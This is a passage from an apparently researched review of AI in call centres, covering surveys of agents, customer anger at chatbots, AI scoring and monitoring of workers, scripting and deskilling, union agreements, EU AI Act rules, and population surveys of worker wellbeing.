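| Said that working conditions had become worse | 60.8% |
| Said that management had consulted workers about the AI | 1.5% |

Complaints rose by 18%. The same workers reported taking fewer calls a day after AI arrived, so complaints as a share of calls rose by more than 18%. Based on the survey's averages, a hypothetical agent whose calls fell from 100 a day to 80 would go from one complaint in every 12 calls to one in every 8. The complaints caused by AI mostly involved irritation (58.5%) or anger (34.6%).

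The shift towards harder calls could explain some of this increase. Nearly two thirds of respondents had also received complaints about the AI itself, so the software was creating difficult calls as well as making them a larger share of the calls workers handled.

Work away from the telephone grew too. The original headline of Lee's article quotes a complaint that staff now spend "an extra hour after shifts" finishing the paperwork from calls. One quotation doesn't show how many agents do this or whether employers pay them for it. If they don't, the extra hour also lowers an agent's hourly wage.

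The sample is small. Several of the percentages cannot come from all 168 respondents but do fit a group of 130, presumably those with AI at work. Even with a random sample of 130, the 60.8% who said conditions had become worse would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The institute also belongs to a union federation that wants a say in how employers introduce AI. It surveyed people only once, so respondents probably gave the number of complaints "before AI" from memory. Agents who are fed up with a chatbot may remember the years before it as calmer than they were.

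Comparing call centres with and without AI would have helped show whether AI caused the rise in complaints. If complaints had also risen at centres without AI, the cause might have been something else, such as a difficult year for customers.

A separate survey of customers by the institute offers some support. Of 706 adults who had used AI systems at call centres, 54.2% were dissatisfied and 18% satisfied. While 40.8% said the AI had not helped resolve their issue, 35% said it had, and agents are least likely to hear from that second group.

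### Fewer calls, but longer ones

Journalists at the Hankook Ilbo interviewed six call-centre workers in early 2026, along with academics, company officials and customers, for *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, published in its sister newspaper, The Korea Times. An agent at Hana Bank reported handling 120 to 130 calls a day, down from about 200, but said each now takes two to three times as long. Older customers might need an hour's help with an app.

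These numbers are probably exaggerated. An agent who was already busy all day and went from 200 calls to 125 would have time for calls 60% longer on average, not two or three times as long. This agent had also moved to loan enquiries, which may take longer with or without AI. Still, the union survey also found that calls had become fewer and longer.

The agent worried more that managers who looked only at calls per agent would see the number fall and conclude that they had too many staff.

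Other agents said the handover from software to a person makes customers angrier. At South Korea's National Tax Service, agents can see a customer's earlier exchange with the chatbot, but the exchange is often too confused to follow. The agent has to ask why the customer called, and the customer, who has already explained this to the chatbot, gets angry again. A clear summary from the chatbot would remove this irritation, and current language models should be able to write one.

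The software also creates extra calls for agents. An agent at KB Kookmin Bank said that the bank's AI sent customers messages about minor matters, such as closing dormant accounts, on Mondays, when the lines were already busiest. BizHankook's *'Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs'* reports that a voice chatbot at a Hyundai insurance call centre rings customers about three times after an accident to check the details. Customers who miss those calls ring back, and agents have to explain why the chatbot called.

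Some customers have learned to get round the chatbot. The agent from Hana Bank noticed a sharp rise in lost-card reports after AI arrived. Customers had discovered that choosing this option got them to a person quickly, and they then raised their real problem. A company that used menu choices to measure its call mix would count many complicated requests as fairly routine lost-card reports, and so underestimate how hard its agents' work had become.

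However, some angry customers hang up before they reach an agent. One told the journalists that she hung up on a credit card company because, after dealing with its chatbot, she would have snapped at anyone who answered. This spared an agent a difficult call, but she then took out a loan at a higher interest rate.

Leaders of South Africa's outsourcing industry have given a similar account of the calls that remain. They say AI is taking routine work and leaving agents with harder problems that take longer, according to *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, November 2026). Nutun, the company behind Zoey, said much the same in September.

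Managers' reports are credible on how long calls last, which they can see, but less reliable on how the harder calls affect agents. Managers also have a commercial reason to stress how complex the work has become. South African firms such as Nutun serve clients in Britain and the United States, and Mzekandaba describes the industry as moving towards a mixture of AI and human agents. Clients who believe that only simple calls can be automated will keep paying for human agents. Still, managers have little to gain from admitting that AI makes their employees' jobs harder, which makes their agreement with the Korean agents more persuasive.

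Workers in Britain's technology industry have reported something similar. *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026*, a collection of testimony that the union United Tech and Allied Workers published in September 2026, concludes that AI applications "rarely remove work; they redistribute and intensify it". Its contributors range from customer-support agents to research scientists, so its evidence is more about technology jobs in general than about call centres. A union's collection of testimony is also likely to attract people with complaints.

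### Being mistaken for a machine

As chatbots spread, customers have begun to doubt whether they are talking to a person. Arik Cheshin and colleagues examined this doubt in *Digital emotional labor*, observing service centres and interviewing agents and managers about text-based service. They found that typing made emotions more subdued. Agents could also use prewritten messages and revise a reply before sending it, for example after a customer insulted them.

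The same conveniences often made agents sound robotic to customers, because expressing emotion became a matter of choosing suitable words. Agents then had to convince customers that they were human, which Cheshin and colleagues call "rehumanization". This differs from both surface acting and deep acting, because an agent who feels sympathy and expresses it sincerely may still have to prove that they are human.

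AI assistants that supply stock apologies, like the one Zhang and Narayandas studied, could make it harder for agents to convince customers that they are human. If chatbots use the same polite formulas, customers have little to tell the two apart, and an agent may need to add a joke or a personal remark. Employers who want every reply to follow the approved wording would be asking agents to sound like the software while customers demanded that they sound like people.

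Telephone agents now face the same suspicion. A South Korean credit card agent told the journalists that an estimated quarter of calls began with complaints about the company's AI, though the company had not shared any figures. One man demanded to know whether the agent was human. When the agent said yes, he accused the staff of letting machines do the work while they collected "easy money". Such calls can hurt because, as in this case, the caller blames the agent for a system that management chose and that has made the agent's job harder.

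Some agents did not know that the system existed. Customers of KB Kookmin Bank kept asking one agent whether she was an AI, so she rang her own call centre, and an AI answered. The bank had been using it for nearly a year without telling her. If the bank had told its agents in advance, they could at least have explained to callers what had happened.

Agents mistaken for machines may also face the curtness that customers showed the chatbot in Luo, Tong and colleagues' sales experiment. A customer who thinks an agent is software has no reason to be more polite, and the agent still feels the rudeness.

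### Why customers accept AI for some calls and not others

Some customers don't want to deal with a human being, and the same software can be welcome in one setting and resented in another. *Constructing Replaceability* (2026), a paper in *Work and Occupations*, examines why the same AI technology replaces identical emotional labour in one context but not in another. It focuses on what it calls "authenticity regimes", which seems to mean shared expectations about when a feeling has to come from a real person. Researchers have usually explained the difference by the nature of the task or the ability of the technology.

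Such expectations could matter in different ways depending on the call. Goetze and colleagues' survey suggested that debtors may feel less ashamed with an AI caller. Korean insurance agents said that when a car had broken down in the middle of a motorway, their main job was to calm the driver. A chatbot could say the same sentences, but a frightened driver may also want to know that a person has understood the danger and taken responsibility for sending help.

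How well the software works also matters. Many of the Korean complaints were about software that did not understand the request. A shop owner who got stuck opening a securities account asked a voice chatbot what to do, and it repeatedly told him to define his request more clearly. Customers like him might be happy with software that worked.

Customers also had complaints that better speech recognition would not have resolved. One bank's system accepted only the polite Korean words for yes and no, and a customer who had got through to an agent was furious at having to use honorifics to a machine. Accepting an informal "yes" would have been an easy way to placate that customer. The man who shouted at the credit card agent objected that he had never asked to talk to AI.

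The Viennese voice menu and the Korean chatbots were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. If most of the customers' anger came from software that didn't work, agents should see less of it as companies upgrade. If it came from wanting a person, upgrades will help only to the extent that customers come to accept software. The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026), published in December, still describes frustrated customers venting at human agents, although companies do not always buy the best software available.

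### Agents who like the change

AI has made the job more pleasant for some agents. AP News' *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025) describes Armen Kirakosian, an agent in Athens who remembered angry customers, endless searching through menus and handwritten notes from a first call-centre job almost ten years earlier. AI now takes notes and shows a full customer profile when the call begins, so Kirakosian may know the problem before saying hello.

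The Viennese agents also had software that displayed a customer's products at the start of a call, but they described it as a sales tool. Before it arrived, they had looked up the account and listened to what the customer wanted. Now the software suggested what else they could sell. Similar information can spare an agent tedious searching or add to the pressure, depending on how management wants it used.

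Larger surveys also contain good news. Calabrio, which sells software to call centres, surveyed more than 500 people who work in them across Europe and North America. *Contact centres report rising morale but AI doubts grow* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 68% were proud of their role, 75% would recommend the work to a friend and 47% saw it as a long-term career. Calabrio links this to a shift away from scripts and speed towards more complex conversations. That is plausible, since the stronger sales agents in Luo and Jia's experiment were happier once AI had removed unproductive calls.

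Agents were less positive about AI itself. In the same survey, 44% said AI tools made their work easier, while 55% were unclear or concerned about what automation might do to their jobs. Only a third knew which of their systems used AI. The rest are poor judges of whether it helps them, so neither the positive nor the negative answers deserve much weight.

Calabrio's survey also included North America for the first time, so a rise in morale since earlier years could partly reflect who answered. Other features of the job may explain the agents' pride. Four in five said they could take a break after a tough call, which would make a harder mix of calls more bearable. Fewer agents received a pay rise, 52% compared with 79% in 2024, so the survey provides no sign that they were earning extra for more complex work.

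ArvatoConnect, an outsourcing company, surveyed 1,000 call-centre agents in Britain. According to CXM's *Workplace Robots Aren't the Problem, Poor Leadership Is*, 94% used AI tools every day and 58% said AI had made interactions with customers smoother and more efficient. About 30% were uncomfortable with how their employer was introducing AI, and 26% were considering quitting. The last figure needs a comparison with agents who don't use AI, because turnover in call centres is so high that a quarter of agents thinking about leaving would not be unusual.

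Both companies concluded that agents needed better training and clearer communication. This may well be right, but it also suits businesses that sell to call centres, because it blames how managers introduce AI rather than the AI itself. The Korean union institute, which has the opposite interest, got the opposite result in its survey.

The surveys may nevertheless all be accurate, because they covered different uses of AI. The British agents used it to draft emails and find information, which resembles the AI assistant that improved the mood of the chat agents in Zhang and Narayandas's study. The Korean and Austrian agents were mainly describing software that stood between them and the customer. An agent can like a tool that finds documents and still dread callers who have spent ten minutes arguing with a chatbot.

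*Rethinking emotional labour in hospitality* (2026), a study of 410 hotel employees, found a similar contrast. Working with service robots was associated with less surface acting and more deep acting, but with more surface acting when employees had to deal with robots and customers at the same time. Hotel work is very different from call-centre work, and the association does not establish that the robots were responsible. But a call-centre agent trying to make sense of a chatbot's notes while an impatient customer waits is also dealing with a machine and a person at once.

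### When job cuts arrive with the software

Agents' accounts are hardest to interpret when an employer introduces AI and cuts staff at about the same time. The Korea Student Aid Foundation, a public body that administers student loans, introduced automated outgoing calls across its call centre. BizHankook reports that 91.5% of the borrowers called this way about overdue repayments never needed an agent. Seven months after introducing the calls, the foundation announced plans to cut the centre's staff from 199 to 148 and move the work from Seoul to Daegu, more than 200 kilometres away.

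The software appeared to have taken over most of a job much like debt collection. Agents still complained that callers asked whether they were real people and abused them because it was so hard to get through. If 148 agents had to take all the difficult calls that 199 used to take, each would get about a third more.

The new system also connected agents to an outgoing call only once the customer had answered. The foundation announced that each agent was now reaching 3.3 times as many customers. Agents therefore wait less between conversations, which managers would count as a gain in efficiency, but some of that waiting was probably the only rest agents had.

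An agent at this centre could be exhausted by callers whom the software had annoyed, by the faster pace, or by the prospect of losing the job or having to move. The union thought the relocation was meant to pressure agents to resign. A survey that asked only whether conditions had worsened since AI arrived would attribute all of this to AI. That would be fair in one sense, since the software made the cuts possible, but it would not show whether the same software would have harmed agents if the foundation had kept all 199 of them.

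Companies that adopt AI do not always cut jobs. *AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데* (roughly, "We thought AI would take call-centre agents' jobs"), a news report by 백 (2026), gives results from a survey of South Korean businesses by the professional-networking company Remember. Of the companies that had adopted AI in customer service, 18% had cut staff, 29% had added some and 45% had moved people to other work. These figures come from employers and count companies rather than jobs, so a few large cuts could outweigh many small increases. Since some companies adopted AI without redundancies, researchers could study their call centres and ask whether agents there report the same strain.

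Threatened redundancies can also influence who speaks to journalists. The KB Kookmin Bank agent who rang her own call centre is Kim Hyun-joo, who leads a union branch for call-centre workers and has campaigned against layoffs. She therefore knows the industry well, but also has a strong reason to stress what the AI gets wrong. Events support her account of one dispute. In late 2023, two of the bank's subcontractors gave notice to about 240 agents, and the bank reversed the decision after protests from unions and politicians. Company officials have since told Kim that cutting so many agents might have left too few to answer the calls.

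## Evidence on monitoring, scripting and loss of skill

When a call centre adopts AI, software may assess every call its remaining agents take. Call centres have recorded calls and timed agents for decades, but supervisors had to listen to a recording to judge it and did not have time to listen to them all. AI has largely removed that limit. Closer monitoring could make the job worse even where AI has taken over some difficult calls, because it reduces agents' control over how they work.

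### How AI scores a call

Software records and transcribes the call, then rates it, usually for sentiment (how positive or negative the conversation was) and compliance (such as whether the agent kept to the script). Managers can use the score to coach the agent, set a bonus or start disciplinary action.

In late 2024, the technology news outlet Rest of World described how software monitored Renzo Bahala, a trainee in the Philippines. He answered calls for an American credit-card company at the outsourcing firm Concentrix. He said the software scored his tone, pitch and use of positive language, as well as whether he talked over the caller and how quickly he solved the problem. He lost marks for stuttering, pausing, mispronouncing a word or leaving the script. His base pay was fixed, but he could lose his incentives or his job if his scores stayed low. A manager sometimes checked the software's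 scores.

At Bahala's previous employer, staff listened to calls at random, so he could occasionally make a mistake or talk to someone for longer without anyone noticing. He answered at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift there, while at his new job he reached 30 before lunch. But the company and callers were also different, and he now had an AI assistant to find information, so the scoring explains at most part of the difference.

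Scoring every call can be fairer than scoring a sample, because a supervisor who plays five recordings may happen to pick an agent's five worst calls. In an invented example where an agent's call scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, the average of five random calls will typically miss the agent's true average by about seven points, and the average of a thousand calls by about half a point. But scoring more calls reduces only random error. If the software takes off three points for an accent, the agent's average will stay three points too low however many calls are scored.

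Sampling also let most mistakes pass unnoticed. If an agent makes a mistake in 20 of 1,000 calls, a supervisor who plays five of the 1,000 has a 90% chance of hearing none of the mistakes. Software can list all 20, and a manager can use that list to plan training or to find a reason to dismiss the agent.

Agents' scores can fall just because the mix of calls has changed. In the invented call centre from the worked example, 80 of every 100 calls are routine. If routine calls score 90 on average and difficult ones 60, agents average 84. After AI takes 60 of the routine calls, half of the remaining calls are difficult and the average drops to 75, even though agents handle both kinds as well as before. An employer could correct for this by comparing each call only with similar calls.

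Rating an agent's tone also rewards surface acting. The agent earns marks for sounding warm, whether or not they feel it, and loses them for sounding flat after an abusive caller. The collection agency Sutton studied already monitored its collectors' emotions, but could not check every call. Bahala had also learned to steer customers towards words such as "perfect" and "great", which raised his score.

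### Sentiment scores in British call centres

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) provides the best recent figures on AI scoring, from a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded. This typically included sentiment analysis, but the figure is for recording, so the share of agents scored by AI could be lower.

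Union representatives at eight call centres told the researchers that sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. If bonuses made up 20% to 40% of pay, as they did at the American software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the largest effect would be 8% to 16% of total pay.

Some workers had seen their performance scores drop after the software arrived, and nobody had explained why. Managers and developers usually told them that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodivergent agents. The survey did not test the software, and a harder call mix could also have lowered the scores. Agents who can't see the scoring criteria can't tell these explanations apart, and many managers also seemed to have little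 idea of how the scoring worked.

At some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a low-scoring call, while at others this was hard to arrange. Workers seemed less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This makes sense, because an agent who can get a mistake corrected loses less money from it and learns what lowered the score. However, the comparison rests on interviews at a handful of workplaces, and a company that lets agents appeal may treat them better in other ways.

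### What managers do with the numbers

In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) argue that how agents experience monitoring depends more on their managers and the company's business model than on the technology. They interviewed 22 workers in Britain, at BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece.

The interviewees made many complaints about the monitoring itself. One BT agent said, "we are monitored to within an inch of our lives". Software recorded how closely agents kept to their schedules, so someone who went on a break at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lost marks, even if a customer had kept them on the line. Another BT worker said agents started with 10 or 11 targets and could end up with 16. In Greece, managers turned the figures into league tables, which one worker said destroyed any sense of being a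 team.

When interviewees explained why the monitoring was or wasn't tolerable, they mostly talked about the people managing them. Supervisors could decide which figures to care about, and some ignored a late break that others would pursue. A BT agent said a bored manager might start monitoring a new statistic. Another had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of an employee would find something on the system to use against them. Supervisors also faced pressure from above, and one said directors picked a new problem each month that everyone below them had to fix.

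Agents could resist monitoring to some extent. Several at BT turned their computers' cameras away, and workers in Greece put heavy objects on their keyboards so that the computer would register activity while they were away.

Many of the BT interviewees belonged to a union and some of the Greek ones did other work, such as content moderation, so the sample does not represent call-centre agents in general. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before language models made it cheap to assess the content of every call. A lenient supervisor can overlook a late break because the recorded time has no effect unless the supervisor acts on it. If the software's score directly affects a bonus, a lenient supervisor can help only if they can change the score. That would still support Dencik and colleagues' argument in one respect, because managers decide whether to link the score to pay.

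### Monitoring, stress and performance

Interviews can't show how much monitoring affects the average worker. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. The table gives the resulting correlations between electronic monitoring and four outcomes. One of these, counterproductive behaviour, means breaking the employer's rules or working against its interests, for instance by deliberately working slowly.

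| Outcome | All studies | Field studies | Monitoring with feedback | Monitoring with performance targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −.10 | −.13 | −.31 | −.25 |
| Stress | .11 | .16 | .27 | .04 |
| Performance | −.01 | .04 | .05 | −.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | .09 | Too few studies to compare | Too few studies | Too few studies |

The overall correlations are small. Monitoring and stress correlate at .11, so they share only about 1% of their variation, compared with the 15% to 23% implied by Hülsheger and Schewe's figures for surface acting and poor wellbeing. On this evidence, monitoring alone explains little of why some workers are more stressed than others.

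Monitoring correlated with stress at .27 when the system gave workers feedback, and hardly at all (−.02) when it did not. The first figure is closer to the situation of agents who receive a score after each call. Constant feedback could well be more stressful than being recorded without feedback. But few studies reported whether workers received feedback, and those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as how strict the employer was.

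Field studies found a link between monitoring and stress, but laboratory studies found none (a correlation of .00). Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm. This is plausible because students monitored for a few minutes in an experiment don't risk losing a job. But laboratory studies usually assign monitoring at random, and most field studies do not. Employers who monitor heavily may also set harsh targets and employ too few people, and those practices could have caused some of the stress in the field studies.

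Monitoring had almost no relation to performance, although employers usually introduce it to improve performance. However, an older paper, *The Invisible Eye*, found that more frequent electronic assessment of workers went with better call quality in field studies that included two call centres. AI scoring makes assessment as frequent as possible, so quality could improve further. But agents may only be getting better at what the assessment counts, as Bahala did with his "perfect" and "great".

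Half of the studies in the meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, so they provide little evidence on software that judges what an agent said and how it sounded. The studies also mostly compare monitored people with people monitored less or not at all. None of them measured the effect of assessing all of an agent's calls instead of a few, which is the change that matters for agents because they were already monitored before AI.

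More recent evidence on stress is similar. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries to study algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, score or discipline work. Algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The links with lost discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed people's tasks and pace, as it has long done in call centres. The harms tended to add up when an employer used several of these practices, which suggests that scoring would make conditions worse for agents who already had little control.

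### Scripts and agents' judgement

Critics of AI in call centres often warn of deskilling, a fall in the skill that a job requires or that the worker keeps. This can happen in several ways, but the evidence is strongest for scripts, which tell agents what to say and so leave them less to decide.

Dencik and colleagues interviewed Rhys at BT, who knew nearly all the procedures for nearly all the products but still had to follow the scripts. The scripts made his calls longer, although the company wanted them short. Bahala, who worked at Concentrix, lost marks for any deviation from his script and said that "it's like we've become the robots". Another Concentrix worker had an AI assistant that indicated when to slow down, speed up or say something with empathy.

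Call centres had scripts long before AI, and supervisors listened in to check that agents used them. But an experienced agent could often depart from the script when it did not suit the caller, because a supervisor was unlikely to hear that call. When software checks every call, agents can no longer do this. Time targets can also discourage skill. A BT worker remembered an older colleague who would listen to the customer before starting on the case. His cases took longer as a result, and the company eventually managed him out.

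Scripts give new agents something to say while they learn, and they help debt collectors give debtors the information that some countries require by law. A centre could require exact wording for that information and leave the rest of the call to the agent. It could also relax the script as agents gain experience.

These accounts show that agents used less of their skill, but not that they lost any. Rhys still knew the procedures he had to recite from the script. A stricter script could nonetheless affect his pay, because in Autor and Thompson's model an employer that no longer needs an agent's knowledge can choose from many more applicants.

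### Relying on an AI assistant

Agents might also forget how to do what the software does for them. Someone who always reads out the suggested answer gets no practice at finding answers, and might struggle with an unusual case that the software gets wrong. This could matter a great deal, because AI leaves people with more of the unusual cases.

The closest evidence in the field studies comes from outages at the software company studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and it suggests that agents learned from the assistant over a few months rather than losing skill. That result may not hold for longer periods or for other kinds of assistant. Many of the agents had learned to do the job without AI, so they had skills to fall back on. A recruit who has the assistant from the first day might never develop them. Software that writes the whole reply for the agent to approve would also give agents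 less reason to think about the problem than optional suggestions do.

AI assistance may affect emotional skills differently from technical ones. An agent can memorise the solution to a common fault after seeing it a few times, but has to judge each caller's mood afresh. Prompts to show empathy might help new agents learn to notice distress, or might make them rely on the prompts. A call centre could test this by switching the assistant off for randomly chosen shifts after a year or two and comparing how well agents calm upset callers on those shifts with how well they did at the start.

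### Beginners without easy calls

AI could also make the job harder to learn by taking over the easy calls that beginners practise on. A new agent who spends the morning resetting passwords gets used to the software, the products and speaking on the phone before having to deal with a furious customer.

The worked example shows how quickly agents could lose this practice with routine calls. Before AI, an agent in the invented call centre takes about 53 routine calls and 13 difficult ones in a 400-minute shift. After AI takes over three-quarters of the routine calls, the agent takes about 27 of each. If AI took all the routine calls, a beginner would have 40 difficult calls in their first shift.

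The beginner would also get more practice with difficult calls, and might learn to handle them sooner if they had time to recover and someone to ask for help. Luo and Jia's sales experiment gives some reason for concern, because the harder calls demoralised the weaker agents. But these agents were weaker performers rather than beginners, so the experiment did not test whether people could still learn the job.

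An AI assistant could replace some of the lost practice, since the one at the software company brought new agents up to standard sooner. But those agents were still learning from the ordinary mix of chats. The experiments and interviews described so far do not cover a call centre that automated its simple calls and then followed new recruits long enough to see how they developed. An employer that did so would need to compare these recruits with others who started on the old mix of calls, and count those who quit during training.

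Companies could still give beginners practice by reserving some routine calls for them, though this would reduce the savings from AI. They could also have beginners rehearse with an AI caller that plays an angry customer. This would be cheap and safe, but trainees may find it much easier to stay calm when they know the anger is artificial.

### What unions have negotiated

Unions have won some limits on monitoring through collective bargaining. In an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre unions at McMaster University in Canada, said that some agreements restrict electronic monitoring and others stop managers from using performance data to discipline people. One forbids managers from searching calls for keywords. Many also include "bumping rights", which entitle an agent whose job disappears to another position in the company.

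A ban on keyword searches limits what a manager can do with a complete set of transcripts. Unionised employers in North America generally need a good reason, or "just cause", to dismiss someone. In the past, a union could answer a complaint about one bad call by pointing to a year of good results or a lack of training. O'Brady says a manager can now search AI transcripts for every mistake made by an employee who has complained about conditions or taken a lot of leave. Even the best agents make mistakes, and arbitrators, who settle such disputes, often don't recognise that the employer has singled someone out. The imaginary agent with 20 mistakes in a thousand calls would be easy to dismiss this way, and so would most of their colleagues.

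An arbitrator could ask the employer for other agents' error rates and compare them. The software that found one agent's mistakes can count everyone's, so the comparison would take little work.

O'Brady's team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individuals, and managers often accepted this. Team scores can still show recurring problems and training needs, one of the benefits Pannini and Benassi say employers expect from scoring every call. But the employer can't use them to identify a struggling agent, whether to help or to punish them. According to O'Brady, such arrangements work best where the law gives workers strong rights and unions are well organised.

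Most agents value working from home, and O'Brady says some file fewer formal complaints to enforce their rights because they fear the employer will order them back to the office. In Britain, Pannini and Benassi found that companies often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, too late to influence how the scores would affect pay or discipline.

The interview shows what unions can obtain, but gives no figures for how many agreements contain these clauses or how well employers follow them. Agents without a union have to rely on the law or on their employer's goodwill.

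### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act restricts AI scoring by banning some emotion recognition at work and regulating other systems that monitor employees. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025).

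The European Commission's guidelines on the ban say that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same example. The ban also covers virtual workplaces, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, so it should protect agents who work from home.

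The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work leaves out two common uses of AI. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. CMS reports that the guidelines therefore allow AI to infer emotions from written text. An employer cannot use AI to measure anger in an agent's voice but can use it to look for anger in the agent's chat messages. Employers also seem to be allowed to score the words in a call's transcript if the software ignores how the agent sounded. If British managers are right that their software analyses only content, the ban would not affect it even if Britain were still in the EU.

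The guidelines also let call centres track customers' emotions by voice, which allows useful tools such as the Dutch software that showed agents how a caller felt. But the ban does not seem to stop an employer from measuring a customer's anger and counting it against the agent, which would penalise the agents who received the angriest callers.

Technology's Legal Edge notes that the guidelines also make an exception for training, provided that the results do not reach the human resources department or affect assessment and promotion. The Act contains no such exception, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court might not accept it.

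### High-risk systems and human oversight

The Act classifies most AI scoring that it does not ban as "high-risk". Employers may use high-risk systems if the systems meet certain requirements, including human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its purpose is to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, even when the results have no formal effect on their pay.

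| Use of AI in an EU call centre | Covered by the ban? | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking agents' anger through their voices | Yes | Not applicable |
| Scoring agents' chat messages or transcripts for their manager | No, if it uses only the words | Yes |
| Giving advice or warnings that only the agent sees | No, unless it reads the agent's emotions | No, unless designed to push agents to produce more |
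| Sending calls to agents according to their past ratings | No | Yes |
| Recording calls solely to meet a legal duty | No | No, unless the employer also uses it to assess agents |

The fourth row is relevant to the mix of calls each agent gets. Software that sent the angriest callers to the agents with the best ratings would be allocating work by individual behaviour, which the draft guidelines treat as high-risk. Sending calls to whoever was free would not count as allocating work this way. The Act would regulate software that gave the calmest agents all the worst calls, but it does not stop an employer from distributing calls that way.

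An employer can't avoid the rules by having a manager approve each score, because under the guidelines human involvement does not change a system's classification. Some low-risk systems are exempt, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, including monitoring tools that score behaviour. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, expects the Commission's guidance on emotion recognition to affect software that detects whether callers are satisfied. Developers would not avoid the rules by saying that the software detects an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion.

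Human oversight requires the people responsible for a system to be able to understand its results and override them. This resembles the right to have a score corrected, which seemed to make British agents less hostile to sentiment analysis. Oversight would achieve little at a company where managers do not understand the scoring. It also does not limit how many targets an agent has or how much of a bonus may depend on them, so even an accurate score checked by a competent manager could make the job miserable.

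The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed these rules for employment systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private call centre that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without following the high-risk rules. The exemption may not last long, since developers often update such software, but the Regulation leaves some doubt about which updates count as significant.

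## Population surveys of AI use and worker wellbeing

The field experiments and interviews each covered a few employers, so they can't show whether AI makes workers in general better or worse off. Population surveys sample people across many occupations, and some follow the same people for years. Their results depend heavily on how researchers study the question. Most AI users say that AI has made their work more enjoyable. But researchers who compare people with more and less AI in their jobs find that wellbeing is either the same or slightly lower among those with more.

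### German workers before and after AI

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year about their work, health and satisfaction with life. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) uses the panel's data from 2000 to 2020. Its main measure of exposure to AI rates occupations by how far AI could do their tasks, rather than relying on whether people say they use it. Each person gets the rating of an early job instead of their current one. Workers who dislike what AI does to their job may change occupation, so if exposure were based on the current job, the exposed group would gradually lose its unhappiest members.

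The researchers then compared how wellbeing changed among workers more and less exposed to AI as it spread through German firms. They used the difference-in-differences method that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used at the software company, and applied it year by year to check whether the two groups' wellbeing was already diverging before AI arrived.

On average, exposure to AI did not measurably reduce satisfaction with life or work, or harm mental health. Physical health improved slightly, mainly among workers without a university degree. The researchers attribute this improvement to less physically demanding work. Call-centre and debt-collection agents are unlikely to benefit much from this change, since they already work sitting down.

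When Giuntella and colleagues instead used workers' own reports of AI in their jobs, they found slightly lower life and job satisfaction. One possible reason for the difference is that an occupation's rating covers everyone in it, including people whose employers have no AI. If only a quarter of exposed workers had encountered AI, and it lowered their satisfaction by 0.4 points, the group's average would fall by 0.1. Self-reports avoid this dilution, but people who are already unhappy with their employer may be quicker to notice and mention new software.

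Self-reports can also miss call-centre agents whose work is affected by AI. An agent may truthfully report not using AI even though a chatbot annoys customers before they reach her. The KB Kookmin Bank agent who learned of her employer's AI by ringing her own call centre would have given the wrong answer for most of a year, while a measure based on occupation would have counted her as exposed.

The finding on satisfaction also changed between drafts of the study. In October 2023, the German labour-economics institute IZA summarised an earlier draft as showing lower job and life satisfaction but no harm to mental health. An effect that appears with some methods but not others is probably small on average, at least for the AI in use before 2021. The data end before companies could buy software that converses fluently with customers.

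### What AI users said in 2022

In early 2022, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers about AI's effects on work in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more, according to *AI and work*.

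The table combines the OECD's figures on data collection with figures on pace and health reported by the technology news site DIGIT. The last four rows cover workers who said their employer's AI collected data about them or their work.

| What workers reported | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| AI increased their pace of work | 75% | 77% |
| AI improved their mental health | 54% | 55% |
| AI improved their physical health | 49% | 65% |
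| Data collection increased the pressure to perform | 62% | 56% |
| They worried about their privacy | 62% | 51% |
| They worried that too much of their data was being collected | 58% | 54% |
| They worried that the data would lead to biased decisions against them | 58% | 51% |

If the same workers answered both questions, at least a third must have said that they enjoyed their work more and did it faster. Working faster need not be unpleasant for someone who finds a document in seconds instead of minutes and can then choose what to do next. DIGIT reports that AI users also said they had more control over the order of their tasks, a kind of control that agents rarely have.

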